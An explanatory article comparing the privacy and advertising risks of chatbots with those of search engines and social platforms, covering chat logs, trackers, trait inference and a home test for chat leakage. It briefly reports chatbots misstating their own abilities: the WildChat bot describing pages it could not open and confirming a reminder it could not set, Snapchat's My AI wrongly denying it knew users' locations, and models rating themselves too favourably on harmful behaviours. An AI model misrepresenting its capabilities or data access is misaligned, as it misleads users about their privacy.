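# Privacy and advertising risks of conversational AI: offline and memoryless models compared with search engines and social platforms

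## What a language model keeps and what the service around it keeps

Conversational AI is software that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best-known examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chat services that combine a language model with a website or app, user accounts and storage, each run by a company that has to earn money from the service. People bring these services questions about their health, finances and relationships, and some of the largest now show ads. Search engines and social platforms, which advertising has funded since around 2000, raised the same worries earlier about what the company learns about a person, which other companies receive it, and who can profit from it. A person can also download a model and run it at home on a computer with no network connection, which leaves advertisers with nothing to collect.

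Most people use something between those two. The model keeps nothing from a conversation, but the software around it may keep all of it, so judging any setup starts with telling them apart.

### How a message becomes an answer

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training sets. When someone sends a message, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It places them in the context window, the text the model can process at one time, along with the company's instructions for the model and the conversation so far. The computer uses the weights to calculate from this text a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until a stop marker ends the answer. This process does not change the weights, and the same file can serve another user a moment later.

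Companies have practical reasons not to update a model's weights after release. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists several obstacles: updates require training infrastructure, the model may lose old abilities as it gains new ones, and each update needs a new safety evaluation. Benchmark reports and security reviews also refer to one specific file, so they would no longer describe a model that changed itself in use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a way for a released model to keep learning without changing that file, but one step in its argument is unresolved, and the method is an exception limited to research.

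Chats can still reach the weights of a later model through the company's records. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to collect the conversations. The conversations did not change GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but the researchers then trained a new model, WildLlama, on some of them.

### Three turns, counted

A stateless model retains nothing from one request to the next. Chatbots can still follow a conversation because the software sends the model the whole transcript again at every turn.

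Suppose a user mentions a pregnancy and asks which painkillers are safe, then asks about long flights, then asks "and at 30 weeks?" The last question makes sense only with the earlier ones, so the third request contains all three questions and both answers, and the model processes all of that text from the beginning. By then, three separate requests have included the mention of the pregnancy.

The average message sizes in WildChat, 296 tokens from the user and 441 in the reply, give an idea of the volume.

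| Turn | What the request contains | Tokens sent | Tokens in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question 1 | 296 | 441 |
| 2 | Question 1, answer 1, question 2 | 1,033 | 441 |
| 3 | Questions 1 to 3, answers 1 and 2 | 1,770 | 441 |

The user typed 888 tokens and the software sent 3,099, about three and a half times as many. That count excludes the company's instructions, which the software also sends every time. The total sent grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Over ten turns of this size, the user would type 2,960 tokens and the software would send about 36,000.

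Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* shows the greeting "Hello, Claude" taking 12 input tokens. A follow-up question takes 30, because the request repeats the greeting and the reply to it. Developers can also write the earlier replies themselves. The model continues from an invented reply as readily as from a real one, since it has no record of its own to check against.

Someone has to store the transcript between turns, and that can be the model provider rather than the user or the developer. OpenAI describes each text request to its models as "independent and stateless", but it also lets a developer send only the new message and a reference to the previous response. OpenAI's servers then supply the earlier text, and OpenAI bills for those tokens again. The model is still stateless, but OpenAI holds the transcript. Anthropic has a comparable feature in beta.

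The context window also limits resending, because it has to hold the reply along with everything before it. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, sets the window to 4,096 tokens by default. At WildChat's averages, the sixth turn would overflow it, because the input is 3,981 tokens and the reply brings the total to 4,422. The software then has to drop some text, often the oldest, and the assistant seems to forget how the conversation began, although the app may still have the full transcript on disk.

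### Four questions about any setup

An assistant's privacy depends on at least four things that vary separately: where the model runs, whether anyone stores the conversations, whether a memory feature is on, and whether connected tools are on.

A local model processes the user's text on hardware the user controls, while a chat service processes it on servers run by the company or a supplier. A chat log is the record of a conversation that the provider or the user's own device keeps. A memory feature also saves facts or past chats and feeds them into later conversations. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of web tracking on 20 chatbots, distinguishes memories the user asked the service to save from memories the service infers from past chats. Both kinds go into the context window with the new prompt.

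An experiment by Tablan and colleagues shows that this kind of memory is separate from the model. They gave Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 an external store, called Spark, for short notes. After each attempt at a simulated bank customer's request, the model generated a note on what had worked or failed, and it could search the notes on later attempts. When the researchers also supplied the right answer after failures, Mistral Large's success rate rose to 2.6 times its rate without notes, with its weights unchanged. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points over its own baseline when it used Claude Sonnet 5's notes. Such an assistant accumulates ordinary text, and whoever holds that text can copy, search or delete it, or give it to a different model.

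Connected tools are anything outside the model that it can read or act on, such as web search, email or files. They can bring in far more information than the user types. For example, Google's privacy notice for Gemini (Google, 2026) lists Search and YouTube history and the page open in Chrome among the information involved when people connect those services.

The table gives a real setup for each of the main combinations. LM Studio is a desktop program for running downloaded models, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting tools to them.

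| Setup | Where the model runs | Conversations stored? | Memory feature? | Connected tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Studio with the network off | User's computer | Yes, on that computer | No | None that need a network |
| LM Studio with MCP tools | User's computer | Yes, on that computer | Only if a tool adds one | Yes |
| Mistral Large on a firm's own servers, with Spark | Firm's servers | As the firm chooses | Yes | As the firm chooses |
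| Claude through Anthropic's API, under a zero-retention arrangement | Provider's servers | No, on eligible models | No | Only if the developer adds them |
| The WildChat bot | OpenAI's servers | Yes, and published | No | No |
| A temporary chat in ChatGPT | OpenAI's servers | For a limited time | No | Depends on settings |
| Gemini with Google services connected | Google's servers | Yes, unless the user changes the settings | Yes, if on | Yes |

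A service can keep records of conversations even when its model is stateless, as the WildChat bot shows. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, checked the bot's published configuration and found that it had no accounts, memory between sessions, web access or file uploads. When one user asked it to repeat an instruction from earlier, it replied that "each interaction with me is stateless". That was correct about the model, but the conversation is now in a public dataset, with the user's consent, along with browser details, an approximate location and a scrambled version of the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

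Researchers could still link separate requests even though the model had no memory of them. Zhao and colleagues assembled 2.7 million requests into about 1.05 million conversations by matching IP addresses, browser details and repeated transcripts. O'Brien and colleagues then used the scrambled addresses to follow people across conversations. They found 144 addresses from which someone had expected the bot to open a web page, and for 26 of these it had happened in more than one conversation. This method needed no login, but it identifies individuals only roughly because several people can share an address.

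An offline model is a local model running with no network connection, but many local models have one. According to LM Studio's *Offline Operation*, chatting and reading documents need no connection, and nothing the user types leaves the device. The program does contact outside servers to search for models, download them and check for updates. Connected tools matter more for privacy. LM Studio lets users attach MCP tools to a local model, and if one of them is a web search, the query goes to whoever runs the search.

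Ollama offers models on its own cloud servers as well as local ones, so a user can switch from local to cloud processing by choosing a different model in the same program. The company says it neither stores nor logs the prompts it processes in the cloud, and it provides a setting that turns the cloud features off. Raycast, whose app can use Ollama's models, lets people connect it to a second machine, such as a home server. The user still controls all the hardware, but every prompt crosses a network.

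Using a model offline can still leave a record of the conversation. LM Studio's *Manage chats* explains that the model does not learn from chats, and gives the location of the folder where the program saves them as files. Anyone who can open that folder can read them.

### What a chatbot's account of itself is worth

ChatGPT opened in November 2022 with no ads, no web access and no memory between conversations. Most services that followed in 2023 were similar, though Microsoft's Bing Chat searched the web from the start. Web search and memory are now common, and Jazlan and colleagues note the recent arrival of ads in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Many users still think of these services as they were at first, and much of the text that companies train models on probably describes them that way too.

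One reason to be wary when a chatbot's reply states that it has no memory or no internet access is that the reply can draw only on the model's weights and context window. Training may have finished before the company built the current product, and the context window holds only what the company's software puts there. Other software does the logging, which may not appear anywhere in the text the model reads. If the instructions do not mention a log, the model has no basis for a correct answer about one but will still generate a plausible answer.

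Chatbots also claim abilities they lack. The WildChat bot could not open links, yet some of its replies summarised pages as if it had read them, and one confirmed a reminder that the bot could not set. O'Brien and colleagues found 450 programming conversations in which a user seemed to expect an ability the bot lacked. The bot explicitly said it could not do something in only 138 of them (31 per cent), and in 25 per cent of those where the missing ability was web access. The count comes from a search for phrases such as "I cannot", so it misses softer admissions, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers' advice that companies should tell users what a tool can do somewhere outside the conversation still applies to newer services.

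Newer and larger models do not seem to describe themselves much better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about their own behaviour with what they then did. When a model was given only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. More specific questions raised it to 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour better, at 0.35. Leading models from three laboratories were no more accurate about themselves than smaller ones. Models also tended to describe themselves too favourably on harmful behaviours. These tests concerned behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a chatbot can report how a company stores its logs. If anything, that task looks harder, because the facts lie outside the model.

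Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, wrongly denied knowing users' locations. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on widely shared screenshots in which My AI said in one reply that it did not know the user's location and in another gave the exact location of the nearest McDonald's. Fortune's own reporters got similar results. Snap replied in *An Explainer* (2023) that My AI collected no new location data and could use a person's location only if that person had already shared it with Snapchat. Snap also updated My AI to make clear in its replies when it had the user's location and when it did not, but the same permission still controlled its access.

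## What search engines and social platforms learn, and how a chat compares

Google Search, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram are free for most people because advertisers pay for them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue (97.6 per cent) from ads in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Its ad revenue for those three months was about $17 for each of the 3.64 billion people who use its apps on an average day.

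Google's parent company, Alphabet, depends on ads somewhat less because its cloud computing business has grown quickly. PPC Land (2026) reported that ads brought in $81.6 billion of Alphabet's $119.8 billion revenue in the second quarter, or 68 per cent. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that Search and related services earned $63.35 billion of the third quarter's $127.58 billion. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) put YouTube's ad revenue at $11.2 billion. Together they made up 58 per cent of revenue, not counting the ads that Google places on other companies' sites.

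Google charges for search ads mainly by the click. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that clicks on ads rose 8 per cent from a year earlier and the average price per click rose 4 per cent, which together account for the 12 per cent growth in Search revenue. Google can earn more by showing ads that people are more likely to click or by attracting advertisers who will pay more per click, and information about the person helps with both.

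### From one search to a later ad

Suppose a man worried about his drinking types "how to stop drinking without rehab" into Google. Google receives the words, the time, the type of browser and an IP address, which gives a rough location. That is enough to pick an ad. An online treatment service may have offered to pay for clicks from people who search for "stop drinking", and its ad can appear above the results even if Google has no record of who is searching. Choosing an ad from what is on the screen now is called contextual advertising.

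A company needs an identifier to connect the search with the man's earlier or later activity. The oldest kind on the web is the cookie, a small file, often holding a random number, that a website leaves in the browser and the browser sends back on later visits. An account is more dependable because the man can use it on both his laptop and his phone. If he has signed in to Google and left the history setting on, Google saves the search to his account. Phones also have an advertising ID, a number that apps from different companies can read, although Apple has required apps to ask permission for this kind of tracking since 2021.

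He clicks the ad and reaches the treatment service's site. Like many commercial sites, it contains a tracker, code that reports visitors' activity for analytics or advertising, and this one reports to Meta. According to *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), these trackers, often called pixels, can collect the page's address and title, the page the visitor came from, and the email addresses, names and phone numbers typed into forms. Meta receives a page title such as "Book an alcohol assessment", then the man's email address when he fills in the form. Google has not passed the search to Meta, but Meta has nearly the same information from the page that the search led to.

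In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Monument, an online alcohol treatment service. The FTC alleged that Monument had sent Meta, Google and other companies information about as many as 84,000 people, including email addresses and records of events with names such as "Paid: Weekly Therapy".

Trackers usually send an email address as a hash, a fixed-length string of characters that a formula computes from the address. Nobody can simply run the formula backwards, but the same address always gives the same hash, so Meta can hash its own users' addresses and look for a match. Hashing therefore protects the address from an outsider who steals the list but doesn't hide the person from a company that already has the address, and advertising companies have many addresses. An email address also links records better than a cookie does, because people keep one address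 for years and give it to shops, clinics and newsletters.

Once the match succeeds, Meta can add the visit to what it already knows about the man, such as his age, the accounts he follows, the videos he watches to the end and the other sites he has visited that use its tracker. Personalised advertising means using stored information like this to choose which ads to show someone. The treatment service describes the kind of person it wants to reach and Meta decides who fits, so the service does not normally see the man's profile.

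An advertiser can also upload a list of emails, phone numbers or device identifiers, called a custom audience, to reach or exclude the people on it. The treatment service might upload its client list to avoid paying to show ads to existing clients, or ask Meta to reach everyone who opened the booking page and left. Platforms will also look for users who resemble the people on a list. According to the FTC, which settled with the online counselling service BetterHelp in 2023, the company uploaded the email addresses of nearly two million current and former clients to Facebook in 2017 to show them ads about referring their friends. BetterHelp had hashed the addresses first, but Facebook could still match them to accounts, and being on the list revealed that these people had sought counselling.

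That evening the man opens Instagram, and Meta holds an auction to decide which ad he sees. Meta, like Google, also estimates how likely he is to respond to each ad, so the highest bid does not always win. In a simplified example, one advertiser bids $2 a click and Meta predicts a 5 per cent chance that the man will click, so showing the ad is worth 10 cents. A rival bids $3 a click, but the predicted chance is 2 per cent, so its ad is worth 6 cents. The first advertiser wins and, in a common design, pays only enough to match the rival's 6 cents, which is $1.20 a click. Meta then earns an average of 6 cents for showing the ad.

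Now suppose stored information shows that the man is twice as likely as average to click on either ad. A click still costs $1.20, but Meta now earns 12 cents on average from the same space. Good profiles help a platform find the people for whom each ad earns the most, so the data is worth collecting even if no advertiser ever sees it.

If the man clicks and books an appointment, the tracker on the confirmation page reports that too. Recording what a person does on an advertiser's site after seeing or clicking an ad is called conversion tracking. The treatment service learns whether its ad led to a booking, and Meta gets another example of the kind of person who books, which it uses to improve later predictions.

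Google does not let advertisers use health conditions to target personalised ads, and Meta's terms forbid sites from sending it health information. The Monument and BetterHelp cases suggest that these rules work only to the extent that advertisers follow them.

Ads on news sites and in small apps can spread data more widely, because many come from open exchanges. When a page loads, the exchange may ask many companies to bid for the space, and the request can include the page's address, a rough location and an identifier. Companies that lose the auction also receive the data. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against the practice, estimated in 2022 that these auctions exposed the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day. The group also counted 4,698 companies that Google allowed to receive such data about people in the United States.

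### How much the platforms collect and how long they keep it

The most detailed official account of the social platforms is the FTC staff report *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), which resulted from orders the agency sent in December 2020 to nine companies, including Amazon, Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The report describes companies that collected information about people's activity both on and off their services. Some bought more from data brokers, including household income, location and interests. The companies also held data on people who did not use their services.

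The agency asked each company to list every kind of data it held and every other company that received the data. Many could not produce either list. The companies had stricter rules for sharing data with outside companies than with businesses under the same owner, which matters when one group owns both a social platform and a chatbot. Many had no written policy on how long to keep data or when to delete it, and could keep it indefinitely.

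FTC staff warned that not every finding applied to every company. Samuel Levine, then director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, complained in the preface that many companies had given incomplete or unhelpful answers, so the report may understate what some of them collected. The evidence is also several years old.

In a study published in January 2024, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports asked 709 volunteers to download the records that Facebook held about their activity elsewhere. On average, 2,230 companies had sent Facebook data about each volunteer, and for some the number was above 7,000. The volunteers chose to take part and may not be typical, and the figure counts only companies that sent data to Facebook, not those that received it. It still gives an idea of how many shops, apps and brokers contribute to one profile.

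In June 2020 Google made automatic deletion after 18 months the default for search and app history in new accounts. For existing accounts, it kept the old default of holding the history until the user deleted it or chose a limit. How far back a person's record goes can therefore depend on when they signed up and whether they changed the setting.

Since the FTC sent its orders, ad tracking has relied less on cookies and more on accounts and email addresses. Apple's permission rule made it harder for one company to follow people across other companies' iPhone apps. Safari and Firefox restrict third-party cookies. Google spent years planning to remove them from Chrome, then dropped the plan in 2025. Advertisers have increasingly sent purchase records and hashed email addresses to the platforms directly from their own servers, where a browser's privacy settings cannot block them. Deleting cookies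 now protects people less than it did in 2020, and using different email addresses for different services protects them more.

### Keywords, clicks and paragraphs

A list of searches can identify someone even without this tracking. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches made by some 650,000 people over three months. It intended the data for researchers and replaced each person's account name with a number, but that number still linked all of a person's searches. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for help with numb fingers. Two New York Times reporters used the searches to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. AOL took the file down, but other people had already copied it.

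Arnold could be identified only by combining her searches. One query suggested a town, others suggested a surname, and very few people matched both. Search companies have been much more careful about publishing logs since then. But chat logs have been published in a similar form, as in the WildChat dataset, which was released with its users' consent. Each chat log entry can contain far more than a search query.

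Bekos and colleagues compare a search of a few keywords with chatbot prompts that describe symptoms, legal trouble or money worries at length. User messages in WildChat average roughly 200 English words, although pasted documents probably raise that figure. The table shows what data the man in the earlier example might leave with each service.

| Where | What he leaves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
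| Search engine | "how to stop drinking without rehab", and the results he clicked | Whether he was asking for himself, a relative or a school essay |
| Social platform | Videos about sobriety that he watched to the end, a group he joined, a visit to a clinic's website | Whether he has a problem or only an interest |
| Chat service | How much he drinks, when it began, that his wife does not know, and that he drives for a living | Whether all of it is true |

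A company that reads someone's search has to guess why they made it, and a long record of clicks improves the guess. In a chat, people give the reason themselves because it makes the answer more useful. They may also describe others who never agreed to use the service, such as a spouse.

The chat format encourages people to write more. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, list several reasons from earlier research, including a sense of anonymity, a tone that seems free of judgement and the convenience of pasting in a long document. They also watched ten computer science students complete tasks with a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The students mostly concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy until an on-screen panel began to point out sensitive details. The study was small and used made-up information,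 so it cannot show how common this is, but many users will recognise the situation of pasting in a whole file to get a summary.

### Inferring traits that nobody stated

People also reveal things without stating them. For more than a decade, researchers have been able to estimate the age, gender and personality of blog and social media authors from their word choice, using statistical programs built for the purpose. Staab and others (2023) were the first to show that general-purpose language models can infer personal traits from ordinary text with no special training. They gave the models Reddit comments and asked for traits such as the writer's location, age and occupation. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. The comment names no city, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and the model gave Melbourne as the location.

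*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, May 2026) tested whether the same thing works on chats that someone has tried to anonymize. Zaman and Garimella paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and answer questions about themselves. The donors had written 1.24 million messages, and the main tests used the histories of 1,057 donors.

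The researchers first used a language model to look for openly disclosed personal information, and it found some in 34.5 per cent of the messages. Work and education made up a quarter of these disclosures, habits 19 per cent, mood and personality 12 per cent, and location 11 per cent. Explicit statements of age made up only 1.5 per cent, and statements of gender 0.3 per cent. The overall share may be too high, because the researchers told the model to assume that people were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise.

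Zaman and Garimella then removed every message in which the model detected the user describing their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They gave the remaining messages to Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, and asked it for each person's age bracket, gender and country. They scored the answers with weighted F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of people in each group that it correctly identifies. A perfect score is 1.

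The table compares the model with two baselines. One always gives the most common answer, and the other is a conventional machine-learning program that uses measured features of the text.

| Trait | Always the commonest answer | Conventional program | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (four in the sample) | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

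The result for country is strong partly because removing self-descriptions left the messages in their original language, and Portuguese pointed to Brazil. Local slang and mentions of currency also helped. Zaman and Garimella describe software in their introduction that strips out names of people and places, but their methods section describes its use only for the count of disclosures, so some place names may have remained in the text. For age, the language model barely improved on the conventional program.

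It needed little text to guess gender or country. For at least half of the people whose gender or country it got right, it settled on the correct answer within the first 5 per cent of the history, the smallest portion the researchers tested. Age took longer, with a median of 70 per cent of the history. Keeping only recent chats would therefore give little protection against guesses about gender or country.

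The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It recognised 89 per cent of the men but only half of the women, and the reasons it gave often cited programming or finance questions as evidence that a user was a man. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, when they wrote fluent English about technical subjects. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An advertiser relying on these guesses would annoy some people and overlook others, and the harm could be greater if the guesses affected who saw ads for jobs or loans.

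Zaman and Garimella also compared chats with older kinds of data. In India, 212 of the donors had shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories as well as their chats, so the model could predict the same person's traits from each source.

| Source | Age | Gender | Religion | Education | Income | Voting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
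| Google Search | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Chats gave the best score for age, education and voting preference, while one of the two kinds of search did better on the other traits. The gender scores look high mostly because 174 of the 212 people were men, and a program that always answered "male" would score 0.74. With so few people, gaps of a few hundredths between sources may be due to chance. Search histories did better on religion by a wider margin, perhaps because people search for festivals, prayers and places of worship by name.

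On this evidence, a chat history is about as revealing as a search history for these traits, though it reveals somewhat different things. Someone who holds the original chats may be able to learn more than this comparison suggests, because the researchers removed messages in which people described themselves. But the filter judged each message separately and must have missed some, so some of the traits counted as inferred may have been stated outright.

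The results may not apply as well to the general population, because the donors came from an online work platform and were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. The researchers tested one model, and a newer one might do better. They measured what a model can guess rather than what any company does with its users' chats.

### How few facts single out one person

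An advertiser can make money from knowing a person's traits without knowing their name. But a stalker, an employer or a journalist may want to know who wrote a particular chat, and ordinary details can be enough to identify the writer, as they were for Thelma Arnold.

One bit of information halves the number of people who could be the writer. Narrowing the roughly 340 million people in the United States to one person takes 28.3 halvings, or 28.3 bits. A fact that is true of one person in *n* supplies log₂ *n* bits.

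Someone might ask a chatbot for career advice over several evenings without giving a name. The conversation could still reveal a city of 100,000 people, the person's sex and year of birth, and an occupation that one person in 5,000 holds. The last column shows how many people in the country would still match after each fact is added.

| Fact | True of | Bits | People who still match |
|---|---|---|---|
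| Lives in the United States | Everyone in the example | 0 | 340,000,000 |
| Lives in that city | 1 in 3,400 | 11.7 | 100,000 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 50,000 |
| Year of birth | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 625 |
| Occupation | 1 in 5,000 | 12.3 | 0.125 |

The facts total 31.3 bits, three more than needed to single out one person in the country. Each extra bit halves the number of people expected to match all the facts by chance, so three bits reduce it from one to 0.125. Given that the writer fits, the probability that somebody else also fits is about 12 per cent. Anyone who found a match on an employer's staff page or a professional register would probably have found the writer.

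Adding the bits together assumes that the facts are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the others, but often they aren't. At one in 5,000, the city should have 20 people in the occupation. If nearly everyone who does the job is a woman, perhaps 19 of them are women, so learning that the writer is a woman rules out one person instead of ten. People in the job are also of working age, so their birth years span about 45 years, not 80. Nineteen people spread over 45 birth years gives 0.42 expected matches, more than three times the first estimate. If a large local employer gives the city ten times the usual number of these workers, the figure rises to about 4, and the description no longer identifies one person.

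The same kind of error can make a person easier to find. If the writer is the only man among those 20 workers, his sex and occupation are enough to identify him in that city, whatever his age.

Studies of real populations find the same pattern. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that 87 per cent of Americans had a unique combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth. Philippe Golle repeated the estimate in 2006 with later census data and got 63 per cent. The gap between the two is a good reason to treat the figure of 0.125 as approximate, but by either estimate these three ordinary facts single out most people.

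The calculation also depends on how precise the facts are. Zaman and Garimella's model guessed an age bracket, and a ten-year bracket supplies about 3 bits, compared with 6.3 for a year of birth. Using the bracket raises the number of expected matches in the first calculation from 0.125 to 1.25, so the description would probably fit somebody else too. A wrong guess hinders identification more, because it rules out the right person. The city and the occupation supply 24 of the 31.3 bits in the example. People tend to state facts like these outright, since work, education and location accounted for more than a third of the disclosures that Zaman and Garimella counted. Someone who wants to stay anonymous in a chat gains more from leaving out their city and exact job than from hiding their sex.

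### What search and social platforms see that a chat does not

One chat covers only what a person chose to type, while Google and Meta also collect data when people are not deliberately telling them anything. The man in the example could keep his drinking out of every conversation and still appear in Meta's records through the clinic's tracker. The FTC's staff found that large platforms track details including reading habits, purchases, location, marriage and children, and that companies combined these with data bought elsewhere. A chat service has none of this unless the user types it, connects another account or lets the company obtain it in some other way.

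Records of behaviour can also be more reliable than text. People ask chatbots about a friend's illness, write fiction in the first person and paste in documents about clients, so what they type may not describe them. A payment at a pharmacy or a phone that spends every night at the same address is harder to misread. A platform with years of clicks and purchases probably has better evidence of what someone will buy next week than a company with a few long conversations, although no published test compares the two on actual sales.

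The contrast is weaker when one company has both kinds of data. Google runs the largest search engine and also the Gemini app, which has reached a billion users, according to Xinhua. Meta and OpenAI now run chatbots and sell ads too. Data from independent chatbots can also reach tracking companies, because some of their websites contain the same trackers as the clinic's. A tracking company that receives an email address along with the title of a conversation can add that title to the profile it already has.

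## Tracing who receives a prompt

Trackers on a chat site run in the visitor's browser and send what they collect from there. The browser can list every request it sends, so anyone can check whether a chat site passes conversations to other companies. Two groups of researchers did this in spring 2026, and in the larger study, half of the sites sent conversation titles to tracking companies.

### Testing a chat site

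The test needs only a desktop browser such as Chrome or Firefox.

1. Create a new browser profile with no extensions, and register at the chat site with an email address used nowhere else. If that address turns up in another company's traffic, it must have come from this registration.
2. Open the browser's developer tools, choose the Network panel, turn on the option to preserve the log, and load the site again. Trackers often send data while a page loads, so the recording has to start first.
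3. Send a prompt with unusual words. An invented question such as "does my parrot Quillan need a passport for Lisbon" is unlikely to match anything else by chance.
4. When the answer is complete, write down the title the site has given the chat and the address of the page. Then start a second chat and click back to the first.
5. Save the log as a file and search it for the prompt, the title, the chat address and the email.
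6. Find out who owns each domain that received a match. DuckDuckGo and the privacy company Disconnect publish lists of trackers and their owners.

The saved file can also contain the cookies that keep the tester logged in, so nobody should post it online.

A plain text search misses many copies of a prompt, because software often encodes text before sending it. Jazlan and colleagues used the prompt "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health question with a request that depends on location. The table shows that prompt in the common encodings, along with a hash of the email address test@example.com.

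| Form | What to search for |
|---|---|
| Plain text | `pregnancy test near me` |
| URL encoding, used in web addresses | `pregnancy%20test%20near%20me` or `pregnancy+test+near+me` |
| Base64, used to pack data into a request | `cHJlZ25hbmN5IHRlc3QgbmVhciBtZQ==` |
| SHA-256 hash of the email | 64 characters beginning `973dfe46` |

Base64 turns every three characters into four, so the result depends on where the prompt starts within a longer message, and searching for the string in the table would find only about one copy in three. Jazlan and colleagues avoided this by decompressing and decoding each request before searching it. They also searched for hashes of each item made with eleven formulas, in several combinations of upper and lower case, because changing one letter's case changes the hash. Someone testing at home can usually limit this step to the SHA-256 hash of the lowercase email.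 On the health, legal and education sites that Bekos and colleagues tested, trackers received conversation text unhashed, while the education and legal sites mostly hashed the email.

Each kind of match gives the other company something different.

| What the request contains | What the company can learn |
|---|---|
| The prompt or part of the answer | The user's own words, or what the chatbot told them |
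| The chat title | A short summary of the conversation |
| The chat address or identifier | Which chat the user had open, but usually not what it says |
| The email or name, plain or hashed | Who the user is, if the company already has the same address |
| Only a cookie or device number | That this browser used the chatbot, and when |

A leaked chat address is more serious if anyone who has it can open the conversation. *LeakyLM* (2026), from IMDEA Networks in Madrid, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity exposed conversations through trackers. In a reply also titled *LeakyLM*, the newsletter writer ndurner argued that the addresses could have given access to the text only at Grok and in some Perplexity configurations. Opening a saved chat address in a browser that isn't logged in shows whether a given site allows this access.

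A company that receives a chat title in one request and an email address in another can link the two if both requests carry the same cookie.

Even if the search finds nothing, the site's operator may be sharing data from its own servers, which the user's browser can't record. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT's website send data to an address on chatgpt.com in formats matching those of two outside analytics companies, Datadog and Statsig. They could not tell from the browser traffic whether OpenAI then passed the data on. People can also read chats without leaving a trace in the user's browser. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that workers at outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

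### What the researchers found

Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 popular chatbots in April 2026 by sending one prompt in a normal chat on each. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party, meaning a company other than the one that runs the site. Analytics companies appeared on all 17 and advertising companies on 12. SeaArt, an image and role-play service, contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session, including Amazon, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok.

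Contacting a third party may reveal little more than an IP address and browser type. But 15 chatbots sent out chat addresses or identifiers, and three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records visits to websites.

Seven of the chatbots had a private or temporary mode. In those modes the researchers found no conversation content or user identity reaching any third party, and only Datadog, Google and the map company Mapbox still received requests. The three sites that sent conversation text to Clarity had no such mode. The researchers started recording only when the private session began, but someone who switches from the normal page may have loaded the trackers before typing the private question.

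Between 6 and 20 May 2026, Bekos and colleagues tested 42 sites, of which 25 were general chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They held several chats on each site and moved between them, as a real user would. On the general chatbots, they used two accounts, one with a Gmail address and one with an address on their own mail server, to ask about the weather in a city and for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods.

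Chat titles went to trackers from 21 sites, and nine sites sent the exact prompt. The 21 include iAsk twice, as a study tool and for its companion mode, so they cover 20 separate services. Thirteen of the 21 were general chatbots. Eleven of those 13 also sent the user's email to a tracker, and at eight of them a single company received both the email and the conversation title or prompt. The table shows how easily a company could connect the email to the conversation.

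| What trackers received | General chatbots |
|---|---|
| Email and conversation in the same request | Writesonic, You.com |
| Email and conversation in separate requests to one company, with a shared identifier | ChatOn, DeepSeek, Manus, ZenoChat |
| Email and conversation in separate requests to one company, with no shared identifier | Kimi, PolyBuzz |
| Email to one company, conversation to another | Character.AI, ChatGPT, QuillBot |
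| Conversation only | Genspark, Grok |

For Kimi and PolyBuzz, the company would have had to link the requests by IP address or browser details, which is less certain. ChatGPT sent the email to Google and the title to Meta, but this separation is only a partial safeguard because Meta may not need the email to recognise someone who is logged in to Facebook in the same browser.

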